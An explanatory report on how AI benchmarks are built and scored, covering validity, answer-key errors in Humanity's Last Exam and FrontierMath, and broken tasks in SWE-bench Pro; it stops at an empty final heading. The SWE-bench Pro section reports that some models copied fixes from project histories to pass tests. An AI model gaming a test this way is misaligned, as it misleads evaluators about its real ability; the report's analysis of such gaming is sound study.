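# A benchmark for every capability: how AI abilities are measured and what the scores can show

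## What benchmarks are and why there is now one for almost everything

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of today's benchmarks test large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and then respond to written instructions with text, computer code or actions on a computer. The tasks can be almost anything with a checkable result, from school arithmetic to fixing faults in real software. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, academics use the scores to chart progress, and governments have begun to write guidance on how to run the tests properly.

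An evaluation, or eval, is any structured test of an AI system. A benchmark is a standardised, scored evaluation, though people often use the two words interchangeably. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines an eval in its developer guide as a task for measuring the quality of a model's output, in which the tester gives the model a prompt and compares its output with a set of ideal answers. That definition fits a benchmark task well, but it doesn't cover other evaluations, such as a month-long study in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a chatbot's help.

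### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has tasks, an answer key or scoring program, a metric that turns the marks into a number, and usually a leaderboard.

A hypothetical chemistry benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions. One asks which gas forms when zinc reacts with dilute hydrochloric acid, and offers (A) oxygen, (B) hydrogen, (C) chlorine and (D) carbon dioxide. The answer key lists B. Software sends the question to the model with an instruction to reply with one letter, extracts the letter from the reply and compares it with the key. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, so 150 correct answers give a score of 75%. Blind guessing among four options would earn about 25%, so the bottom quarter of the scale carries almost no information. A model that knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 75% on average.

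Coding benchmarks check what the code does, because the same function can be written in too many ways for an answer key to list. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. The scoring program runs unit tests, which check the function's output on inputs with known results. The list 3, 9, 5 must give 5, and the list 7, 7, 2 must give 2. The model gets the point only if every test passes. A function that sorts the list and takes the second number from the top would pass the first test but fail the second, where it returns 7. Without a test in which the largest number is repeated, this faulty function would have earned the point.

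Models often give a different answer each time, so coding benchmarks may allow several attempts. The usual metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If testers collect n attempts and c of them pass, they estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Pass@1 matters to someone who needs working code on the first try, and pass@5 is relevant to someone who can check five candidates and keep a good one.

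Essays and advice have no answer key or unit test, so the designers write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. A person or another language model then marks the answer against it.

A leaderboard ranks models by their results, which are often percentages. Some leaderboards use other scoring systems. For example, the chess leaderboard in *Evals*, Google DeepMind's public catalogue of its own benchmarks, ranks models with a statistical skill rating, much as chess federations rank players. In each case, the tester runs the model in a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or cost that the tester has chosen.

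### Other ways of testing a model

Nine countries and the European Union work on shared methods for measuring advanced AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only tests that software can mark and leaves several other methods to separate guidance.

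In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find ways around its safeguards. They change tactics as they go, and one success can matter more than many failures, so an average score is of little use. A human uplift study compares people who do a task with an AI system's help against people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. It measures how much the system changes people's performance, which can be a small amount even when the system does well alone. In expert assessment, specialists judge whether a model's work reaches a professional level. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, since a model that can write a convincing lie may rarely tell one.

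The network also sets aside agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools and works through a long task in many steps. The distinction is not always clear, because many tests of agents have fixed tasks and fixed scoring. Those tests are benchmarks for the purposes of this report, though they are harder to set up.

Benchmarks dominate mostly because they are easy to repeat. Once the chemistry questions exist, testing another model takes a few minutes of computing, while another uplift study requires recruiting people again. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar case in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice inviting comments on draft guidance. It says such tests are especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, though they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". But the International Network for Advanced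 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate marking pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily mark and away from the ones they care about.

### From single tasks to suites

Early benchmarks tested one skill each. MNIST, from 1998, consists of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, all centred and the same size. Different people wrote the digits in the training and test sets. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a language benchmark, has 273 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and the model must work out what the pronoun refers to. Researchers often trained a separate system for each dataset, so each system's purpose was clear.

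GLUE (2018) combined several language-understanding tasks under one overall score. The harder SuperGLUE followed in 2019, once models had caught up. By then, developers had started to train one large model on general text and find out afterwards what it could do, so benchmarks needed to test a wider range of abilities. MMLU (2020) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and professions. BIG-bench (2022) gathered more than 200 tasks from many contributors. HELM (2022) broadened both the tasks and the scoring, and reports measures such as toxicity and efficiency alongside accuracy.

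Later benchmarks had models do work instead of answering questions. SWE-bench gives a model a real software project with a reported bug and uses unit tests to check the fix. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers tasks from people's jobs. Safety researchers meanwhile built tests for harmful abilities, such as breaking into computers or carrying out malicious requests. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book on how developers refine language models, attributes this progression to training, since popular benchmarks reflect whatever developers were training for at the time. In 2022 and 2023 developers focused on basic knowledge and a good chat style, and later on wider sets of skills.

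Benchmarks now cover a very wide range of abilities. Google DeepMind lists a 1,000-prompt test of short factual answers, a 900-prompt test of web research in 17 fields, a test of keeping track of repeated passages in long texts, and a test for agents that control robots. These agents must, for instance, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close. The US government is adding more benchmarks through a voluntary NIST programme, which will start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, using data that developers are not meant to train on (Defense One, 2026).

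### How many there are

Nobody has a full count of AI benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest figure. It describes a shared database of results that had been scattered over papers, leaderboards and log files, covering 2,273 distinct benchmarks and 22,235 models. The count includes every benchmark with at least one recorded result in the database, so some may have gone unused for years.

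A narrower count gives a better idea of what developers of leading models report. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) started from well-known recent models, followed every comparison in their release documents and added the main leaderboards, reaching 316 benchmarks and 188 models by May 2026. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer documents for the years 2022 to 2025. A single release can include dozens of benchmarks. Qwen3.5 came with 40 rows of language results and Kimi K2.5 with 43.

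However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found scores for only 4,493 (7.6%) of the 59,408 possible pairings of a model with a benchmark, an average of about 14 models per benchmark. After they merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 results and benchmarks with results from at least eight models, 133 benchmarks remained. So even when a benchmark exists for an ability, there may well be no score for the model a reader wants to know about.

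All these counts leave out private tests, of which there could be a great many. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) reports that the company's teams have made dozens for particular products and internal workflows, and urges other firms to do the same. For example, a firm that wants a model to turn customer emails into booked sales demonstrations has its experts collect example emails with the responses they would want, then reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorts the errors into types. It then builds the test from the examples and the error types.

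### Why developers and governments want more of them

Buyers want to compare products, but they often can't choose one from a general ranking alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. One model shortlists 40 people, including 19 of the strong applicants, and another shortlists 12, including 11 of them. The first has better recall, meaning it finds a larger share of the strong applicants (95% against 55%). The second has better precision, meaning a larger share of its shortlist is strong (92% against about 48%). A firm worried about missing talent should choose the first, and a firm with little time for interviews should choose the second. This is one reason companies write their own tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its general tests cannot show how well a model will do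 in a specific workflow.

Developers need scores long before they have a product to sell. According to the RLHF Book, every training decision, from the mix of data to the choice of which saved version to release, is "made off benchmark numbers". Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, calls evals "incentives for the research community" and thinks a key job of a team's leader is to dictate which eval the team should optimise. On this view, a new benchmark partly determines what developers work on next, so someone who wants models to improve at genomics, for example, has a reason to write a genomics benchmark even if existing tests already rank the models well.

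The enthusiasm has spread to people who build products on top of models. The documentation for OpenAI's open-source testing software calls writing good evals "one of the most impactful things you can do" and cites the company's president, Greg Brockman, in support. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* is sceptical of this enthusiasm. It says that the term "evals" was barely known in product development in early 2025 and that everyone now uses it for different things, often just for getting one model to judge another.

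Forecasters use benchmarks too, by plotting how each new generation of models does on the same tasks and extending the line. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, plots the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Hours are easier to interpret than percentage points, but the forecast still depends on the trend continuing and on the tasks resembling the work people want to predict.

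Safety is another reason to test AI abilities. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) presented evaluations as a promising way to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. If a test reveals a dangerous ability before it appears in real use, developers have a chance to act. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since published policies that tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which requires some test for each ability a policy names.

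The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, so benchmarks alone would not be enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the accompanying Code of Practice calls for reproducible evaluations whose results hold outside the test. Current practice seems to fall short of this. Batzner and colleagues found 31 different formats for reporting results and argue that the field lacks even the basic standardisation that reproducibility requires.

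### Two questions about the scores

All of these uses assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. The 75% on the invented chemistry test might come from knowing chemistry, ruling out implausible answers, or having seen the questions in training, and evaluators can't tell these apart from the score alone. A benchmark's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, and its construct validity is how well the score reflects that ability.

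Most of them also assume that knowing many scores amounts to knowing what a system does. Someone with a trustworthy score for one model on each of the 2,273 benchmarks in the database would know a great deal about how it performed on those tasks, under those conditions. It is much less clear how well she could predict its behaviour on a task nobody had thought to put in a benchmark.

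## Deciding what a benchmark is to measure

A manager choosing a model for her team and an economist studying jobs may mean quite different things by "software engineering ability", and neither meaning determines which tasks to test. Anyone building a benchmark for it has to pick a meaning, write it down and then find tasks that fit.

### From a vague ability to a score

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes this process using terms from Wallach and colleagues. The background concept is the various meanings that different people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the one definition the designers choose for their purpose. The measurement instrument is the tasks plus the scoring method, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

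For software engineering, the background concept includes talking to users about what they need, designing a system, writing it, repairing its faults and keeping it working for years. SWE-bench narrows this to, roughly, fixing reported bugs so that the tests pass. This is a reasonable choice because public software projects keep records of old bugs and their fixes, and running the tests takes little compute. But it leaves out the rest of an engineer's work, and a fix can pass the tests and still have faults they don't check for.

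A shop's website might promise free delivery on orders of £50 or more but charge for delivery on an order of exactly £50. An engineer at the shop might ask the owner what customers expect, or decide to redesign the pricing code because it is such a mess. The definition leaves out both, because the model starts from a bug report that someone else has written.

The designers then have to choose bugs, and will probably take them from public projects with good tests because these bugs are easy to get. This leaves out private company code and complaints like "the checkout feels broken" that nobody turned into a clear report.

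Scoring patches by tests also fails to measure how easy the code will be to maintain. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a bug excludes orders of exactly £50. The tests check that a £50 order now ships free and that £49 and £51 orders behave as before. One patch changes "more than 50" to "at least 50". Another leaves the faulty comparison alone and adds a special case for orders of exactly £50. Both patches pass, so they get the same score. But when the shop raises its threshold to £60 the following year, the second patch will still give free delivery to £50 orders and wrongly charge for delivery on £60 orders.

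People can overstate a benchmark result when they report it. If a model fixes 210 of 300 bugs, its 70% score supports the claim that it can repair many well-described bugs in projects like these, but not that it can do 70% of a software engineer's job. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies the standards of psychological testing to language models, treats validity as an argument for one interpretation of a score rather than a property of the test. So it makes little sense to call the bug benchmark valid or invalid without saying which interpretation of its scores is meant.

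### What would count as evidence

Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They judge a test by several kinds of evidence, and it can fail on any of them.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The designers of a benchmark made up of bug-fixing tasks could ask experienced engineers what their work involves and how long each part takes. If bug fixing took up only a fifth of their time, that would count heavily against calling the benchmark a test of software engineering, however good the individual tasks were, but not against calling it a test of bug fixing.

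Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should show some agreement if they all measure mathematical reasoning. If a second team built a bug-fixing benchmark from different projects, and the models that did well on the first benchmark were no better than average on the second, at least one of the two would be measuring something other than bug-fixing ability.

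Discriminant validity requires the score to correlate less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Suppose the bug benchmark, across 20 models, correlates at 0.85 with the second bug benchmark and at 0.4 with a history quiz, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion. That is a reasonable result, but if the correlation with the history quiz were also 0.85, the bug scores might reflect little more than how large and well trained each model is.

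Convergent evidence, meaning agreement with other benchmarks, is weak on its own. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose designers claim that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The scores might agree only because they all depend on how much computation went into training each model. And if the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, agreement with them is a reason to doubt the new one. Factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many scores, is one way to investigate why the scores agree.

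Predictive validity is how well a benchmark score predicts performance elsewhere. Suppose one model scored 70% and another 50%, but when both worked on a company's code, its engineers accepted the same number of repairs from each. The benchmark would then have failed to provide what most of its users want from it. Evidence of predictive validity is probably the most useful kind for anyone deciding whether to adopt a model, but it is expensive because it requires trials in real use.

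### How much evidence designers give

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark papers deal with any of this. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic papers, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

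Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but about half of the definitions were contested, for abilities such as "harmlessness" on which researchers disagree. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, the use of whatever data is at hand. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with convenience sampling using benchmarks that take questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

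Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 71% is better than one that scores 69% or whether the difference is due to chance.

The 53.4% comes from a generous count, which includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Evidence of predictive validity was much rarer. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but their detailed coding shows that only 23 papers did so, and that most of the 31.2% had benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic.

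These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, their disagreement is very unlikely to mean that the true number of comparisons is in the hundreds rather than near 23. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Branford and Kraft conclude from such findings that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That goes further than the review, since a missing argument for validity doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. Bean and colleagues checked GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against their own recommendations. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics, although models scored lower on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because they had seen the originals in training. They had doubts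 about reading the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", as some people do.

### Benchmarks that claim to be general

The reviewers also checked whether each paper's claims stayed within its own definition, and found that they did in 435 cases and did not in 18. So benchmark creators may not be the main source of exaggeration. Sühr and colleagues give an example of how it can arise later. The creators of MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects, wrote in 2020 that it measured knowledge acquired in training. Four years later, the paper that introduced its successor, MMLU-Pro, listed MMLU among benchmarks that measure "general intelligence", a claim MMLU's creators had never made.

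*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can earn the label "general". Others had criticised benchmarks before, but this was an early and full case against "general" ones. It mainly criticises ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, an early suite of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as milestones towards flexible, general AI. But each is a limited set of tasks that particular people assembled, partly from what was available, and nobody had a full list of visual or linguistic abilities to sample fairly. The paper compares such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world.

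An arbitrary choice, such as how many questions to include on each subject, can change which model ranks higher. According to Sühr and colleagues, MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 80% of the law questions and 40% of the chemistry questions right, while model B gets 60% and 90%. Over all 2,066 questions, A leads by 74% to 64%. If the two subjects counted equally, B would lead by 75% to 60%. No theory of intelligence justifies counting law almost six times as much as chemistry, so a ranking by "general intelligence" would depend on how many questions the designers happened to find.

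### Why exams for people mean less for models

Human exams seem to spare benchmark designers from deciding what to measure, since a profession has already decided. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers.

The percentile itself is doubtful. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it matched a chart for the February sitting of a similar exam in Illinois, when most candidates are people who failed in July. On the July chart, the same score was at about the 68th percentile. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was between the 45th and 48th, and only around the 15th on the essays. The original researchers rejected his conclusion,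 according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

Even an undisputed percentile wouldn't show that GPT-4 was as good a lawyer as the people it beat. Martínez notes that lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions, and that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because it absorbed so much text in training. The exam can be a rough indicator for human candidates because people who have learned the rules have usually picked up other skills too, such as reading a case closely. The same skills may not go together in a model. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an older example of the problem. Developers can work out the abstract solution to an intelligence test and write it into a program, as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY, but the program's score then reflects the developer's intelligence.

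Psychologists call the condition that fails here "measurement invariance". A test has it if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write this as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ the hidden ability, g the group and F the distribution of scores. In a simple linear version, X = α + λξ + ε, where α is the score of someone with zero ability, λ is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and ε is random error.

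Suppose that for law graduates α is 50 and λ is 10, so a score of 80 indicates an ability of 3. If memorised text raises α to 75 and lowers λ to 5 for language models, the same score indicates an ability of 1. Interpreting the model's score on the human scale would therefore overstate its ability.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test of invariance by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a standard personality inventory. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits that the inventory finds in people. An exam with right answers might hold up better than a questionnaire, but citing a bar exam percentile as a sign of legal skill requires the same kind of check.

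### Whether a benchmark builds in a theory

The remedy so far has been to define the ability more carefully and collect better evidence. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that the problem goes deeper, because deciding what counts as success on a task already means adopting a theory of the ability. In this account, people then treat success as proof of the ability, developers build systems to succeed, and eventually the ability's name comes to mean whatever the benchmark can detect. This is worse than ordinary gaming, in which everyone can still see the original goal. If the field reported bug-fixing scores as "software engineering" for long enough, people might stop noticing that the scores leave out design.

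Kalaitzidis uses the example of a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn on their own from experience, which they say current systems hardly do after release. They suggest measuring how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task compared with a person. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass because its earlier training had prepared it well, without learning anything from its environment. He proposes that testers cut off feedback from the environment and see whether the system's improvement changes.

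The usual reply is that a shared test can be useful even when the theory behind it is wrong. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, accept that "Every evaluation instantiates a theory of what matters" but don't regard benchmarking as a mistake. They write that until the late 1980s, AI had many competing theories of intelligence and no common way to settle disputes, which contributed to cycles of hype and disappointment. Shared datasets with automatic scoring let researchers compare methods without first agreeing on what intelligence was.

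Machine translation is a good test of the two positions. Neural methods existed by 1997, but statistical methods did better on the benchmarks and dominated for many years. Once there was enough computing power and data, neural systems did better on the benchmarks too. The benchmarks may well have delayed the better approach, which supports part of Kalaitzidis's complaint. But researchers weren't stuck with statistical methods, because the benchmarks did eventually show that neural systems worked better.

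Sühr and colleagues discuss another version of the reply, Hardt's argument that benchmarks rank models reliably even when the scores mean little. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and another image benchmark, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order held. Sühr and colleagues caution that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and that other studies found no relationship between results on old and new test sets, or even an inverse one. Competing language models rarely share training data, so Hardt's argument gives less support to their leaderboard rankings.

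Kalaitzidis also sets a demanding standard, that a benchmark should separate systems with the right internal mechanism from systems that reach the same result another way. A company that needs its bugs fixed has little reason to care about this difference unless it affects results when conditions change. He seems to accept this, because he says his framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. That makes predictive validity the test of his framework, but he hasn't run the comparison. His argument gives designers a good reason to state their theory of the ability being measured, but it doesn't yet show that imperfect benchmarks stop a field from progressing.

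The reply is weaker for abilities like "being safe". Readers could tell whether a translation was good, whatever the benchmark rewarded. Lotfi and colleagues argue that whether a system is safe or aligned with human values depends on criteria that people have to agree on first. There may therefore be no independent way to show that a benchmark uses the wrong criteria.

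## Writing the tasks and checking the answers

Once designers decide what a benchmark should measure, someone has to write the tasks and check the answers. Both jobs get harder as models improve, because very few people can answer the questions that the best models get wrong. Designers usually recruit experts to write questions with one checkable answer, discard any that current models solve, and have other experts review the rest.

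### The making of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected the questions from about 1,000 contributors, with a $500,000 prize pool as an incentive (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

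Every question needed a definite answer, so the organisers barred open-ended ones. A biologist could ask which enzyme catalyses a particular reaction, but not how to find out whether the enzyme matters in a disease, though the second question is arguably closer to her real work.

The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which roughly 13,000 stumped the models. Reviewers with relevant expertise then helped cut these to the final 2,500. They could read the author's explanation of the answer, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify it in full if that would take more than five minutes.

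### Two side effects of discarding solved questions

The models used to filter the questions were bound to do badly on the finished exam, because the organisers had removed the questions those models could answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". A launch score of a few percent therefore mostly shows that the filter worked, and is weak evidence of how far models are behind human experts.

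The filter can also make later models look better than they are. Suppose a teacher has 100 questions and throws out the 80 that one pupil gets right. That pupil would score 0% on the remaining 20. A classmate who would also have got 80 right, but a slightly different 80, might get 8 of those 20 right and score 40% without being any better at the subject. Similarly, a new model can beat the filter models on HLE partly because nobody used it to choose the questions.

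The other side effect is that wrong answer keys become more common. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. The models solve 760 of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. A model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the question's author or by a lucky guess, so probably almost all of the 50 bad questions remain too. The share of wrong keys then rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240). If reviewers catch half of the bad questions and reject none of the good ones, about 12% of the remaining questions still have wrong keys.

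Other researchers check the answer key when nearly every model fails a question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Comparison with the original exam materials showed that the key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. One of the wrong answers listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. HLE's filter favours the kind of question that this check would flag.

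### How many of the exam's answers are wrong

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It had noticed errors in them while testing its own agent, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, an online discussion of the audit. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used both human review and AI analysis, judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading in light of published research, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

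The HLE organisers, Phan and colleagues, then ran their own check. In a revised version of their paper, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. That second figure rises to 25% if an answer counts as disputed when only one reviewer dissents, so much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may come from the definition of an error. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep updating.

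The largest correction so far comes from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation, and had several models attempt each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain.

The 1,143 corrections covered 46% of the exam, but some changed only the author's explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The models' results can be used to estimate the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3% after the corrections, or by about 10 points. On the changed questions alone, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, or by about 38 points. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about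 10/38 of the text-only set, or 26%. The same calculation gives about 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and two Claude models.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The answer key gave less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, because the acceptance rule compares the two models' probabilities, which are the same in theory. The question didn't specify whether it meant the theory or the hardware, so an engineer might defend the original answer.

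The experts who decided what to correct in the new edition could see the models' answers, so some of the new keys may be biased towards the answers models tend to give, which would raise scores. This bias is unlikely to explain all 38 points, and the wrong keys that FutureHouse found are independent evidence that the original review missed many.

The errors affected the scores much more than the ranking. The seven models in the main results table kept their order, although the gap by which DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from about 5 points to 2.4. The faulty exam would therefore still have shown which of these models was best on these questions.

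### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a similar flaw even though expert mathematicians had vetted it. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced on 12 June 2026 that 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) had contained errors. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, the main set, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest set. This left 338 problems.

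The error rate was 38% in Tier 4 and 43% in the lower tiers. But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems and only 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the lower tiers. This could mean that research-level problems are harder to repair, though the numbers are small.

Even small errors like these can ruin a problem. If a problem asks for the number of objects with some property and its writer overlooks a single case, the answer key might list 1,259 when the correct answer is 1,260. A model that solves the problem correctly then gets no credit. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly the same, much as they did for HLE.

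### Scores above the apparent ceiling on SWE-bench Pro

Both corrections raised scores, but errors in coding benchmarks can distort scores in either direction. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, takes its tasks from past changes to real software projects and uses hidden tests to check the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it gave up on an older version, SWE-bench Verified.

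The following day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from the AI model Claude. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task for the forum software NodeBB was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. Another task's tests would fail a model that wrote the "is not one of" operator correctly, because they came from a version of the software in which that operator did the same thing as "is one of".

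OpenAI reached a similar verdict in July and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

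If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, a model that submitted only correct solutions could pass at most 70%, or about 512 tasks. But the best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is 587 tasks. To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about 75 broken ones.

This is partly because "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too weak. An incomplete solution can pass these tests, so the tasks don't lower the highest possible score. OpenAI's agents put 4.1% of all tasks in this category, while the engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4%. The table shows the result of counting all these tasks as passable and every other broken task as impossible.

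| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Ceiling if all broken tasks are impossible | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Ceiling if tasks with weak tests are passable | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Tasks still to explain at a score of 80.3% | 26 | 36 |

Weak tests therefore account for only some of the excess. Models may also be able to pass the remaining broken tasks. OpenAI describes overly strict tests as rejecting "many functionally correct submissions", so some may still pass. For example, a test might require a function to be named "getUserByToken" when the instructions never mention that name, but a model could still choose it because similar functions in the project follow the same pattern.

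A model might also reproduce the expected details because the original fix was in its training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that such exposure helped models pass the benchmark's underspecified tests. Or the model might look up the fix during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

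Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays a test by the coding company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access. The lower score is below both adjusted ceilings in the table, as one would expect if copying had produced the excess, but a second-hand report on one model can't establish that it did.

The audit could also have counted too many tasks as broken. A commenter on the LessWrong post who checked the whole benchmark judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. If 15% is correct, the highest possible score would be 85%, and a score of 80.3% would need no special explanation.

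OpenAI's audit directly supports the explanation that the tests are weak, and its definitions also allow for lucky passes on strict tests. The evidence for copying and memorisation on SWE-bench Pro comes from other sources. Comparing pass rates on sound and broken tasks, with the project history hidden, would help considerably to distinguish these explanations. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a difference of a few points between two models near 80% is weak evidence of which is the better programmer.

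### What automatic scoring leaves out

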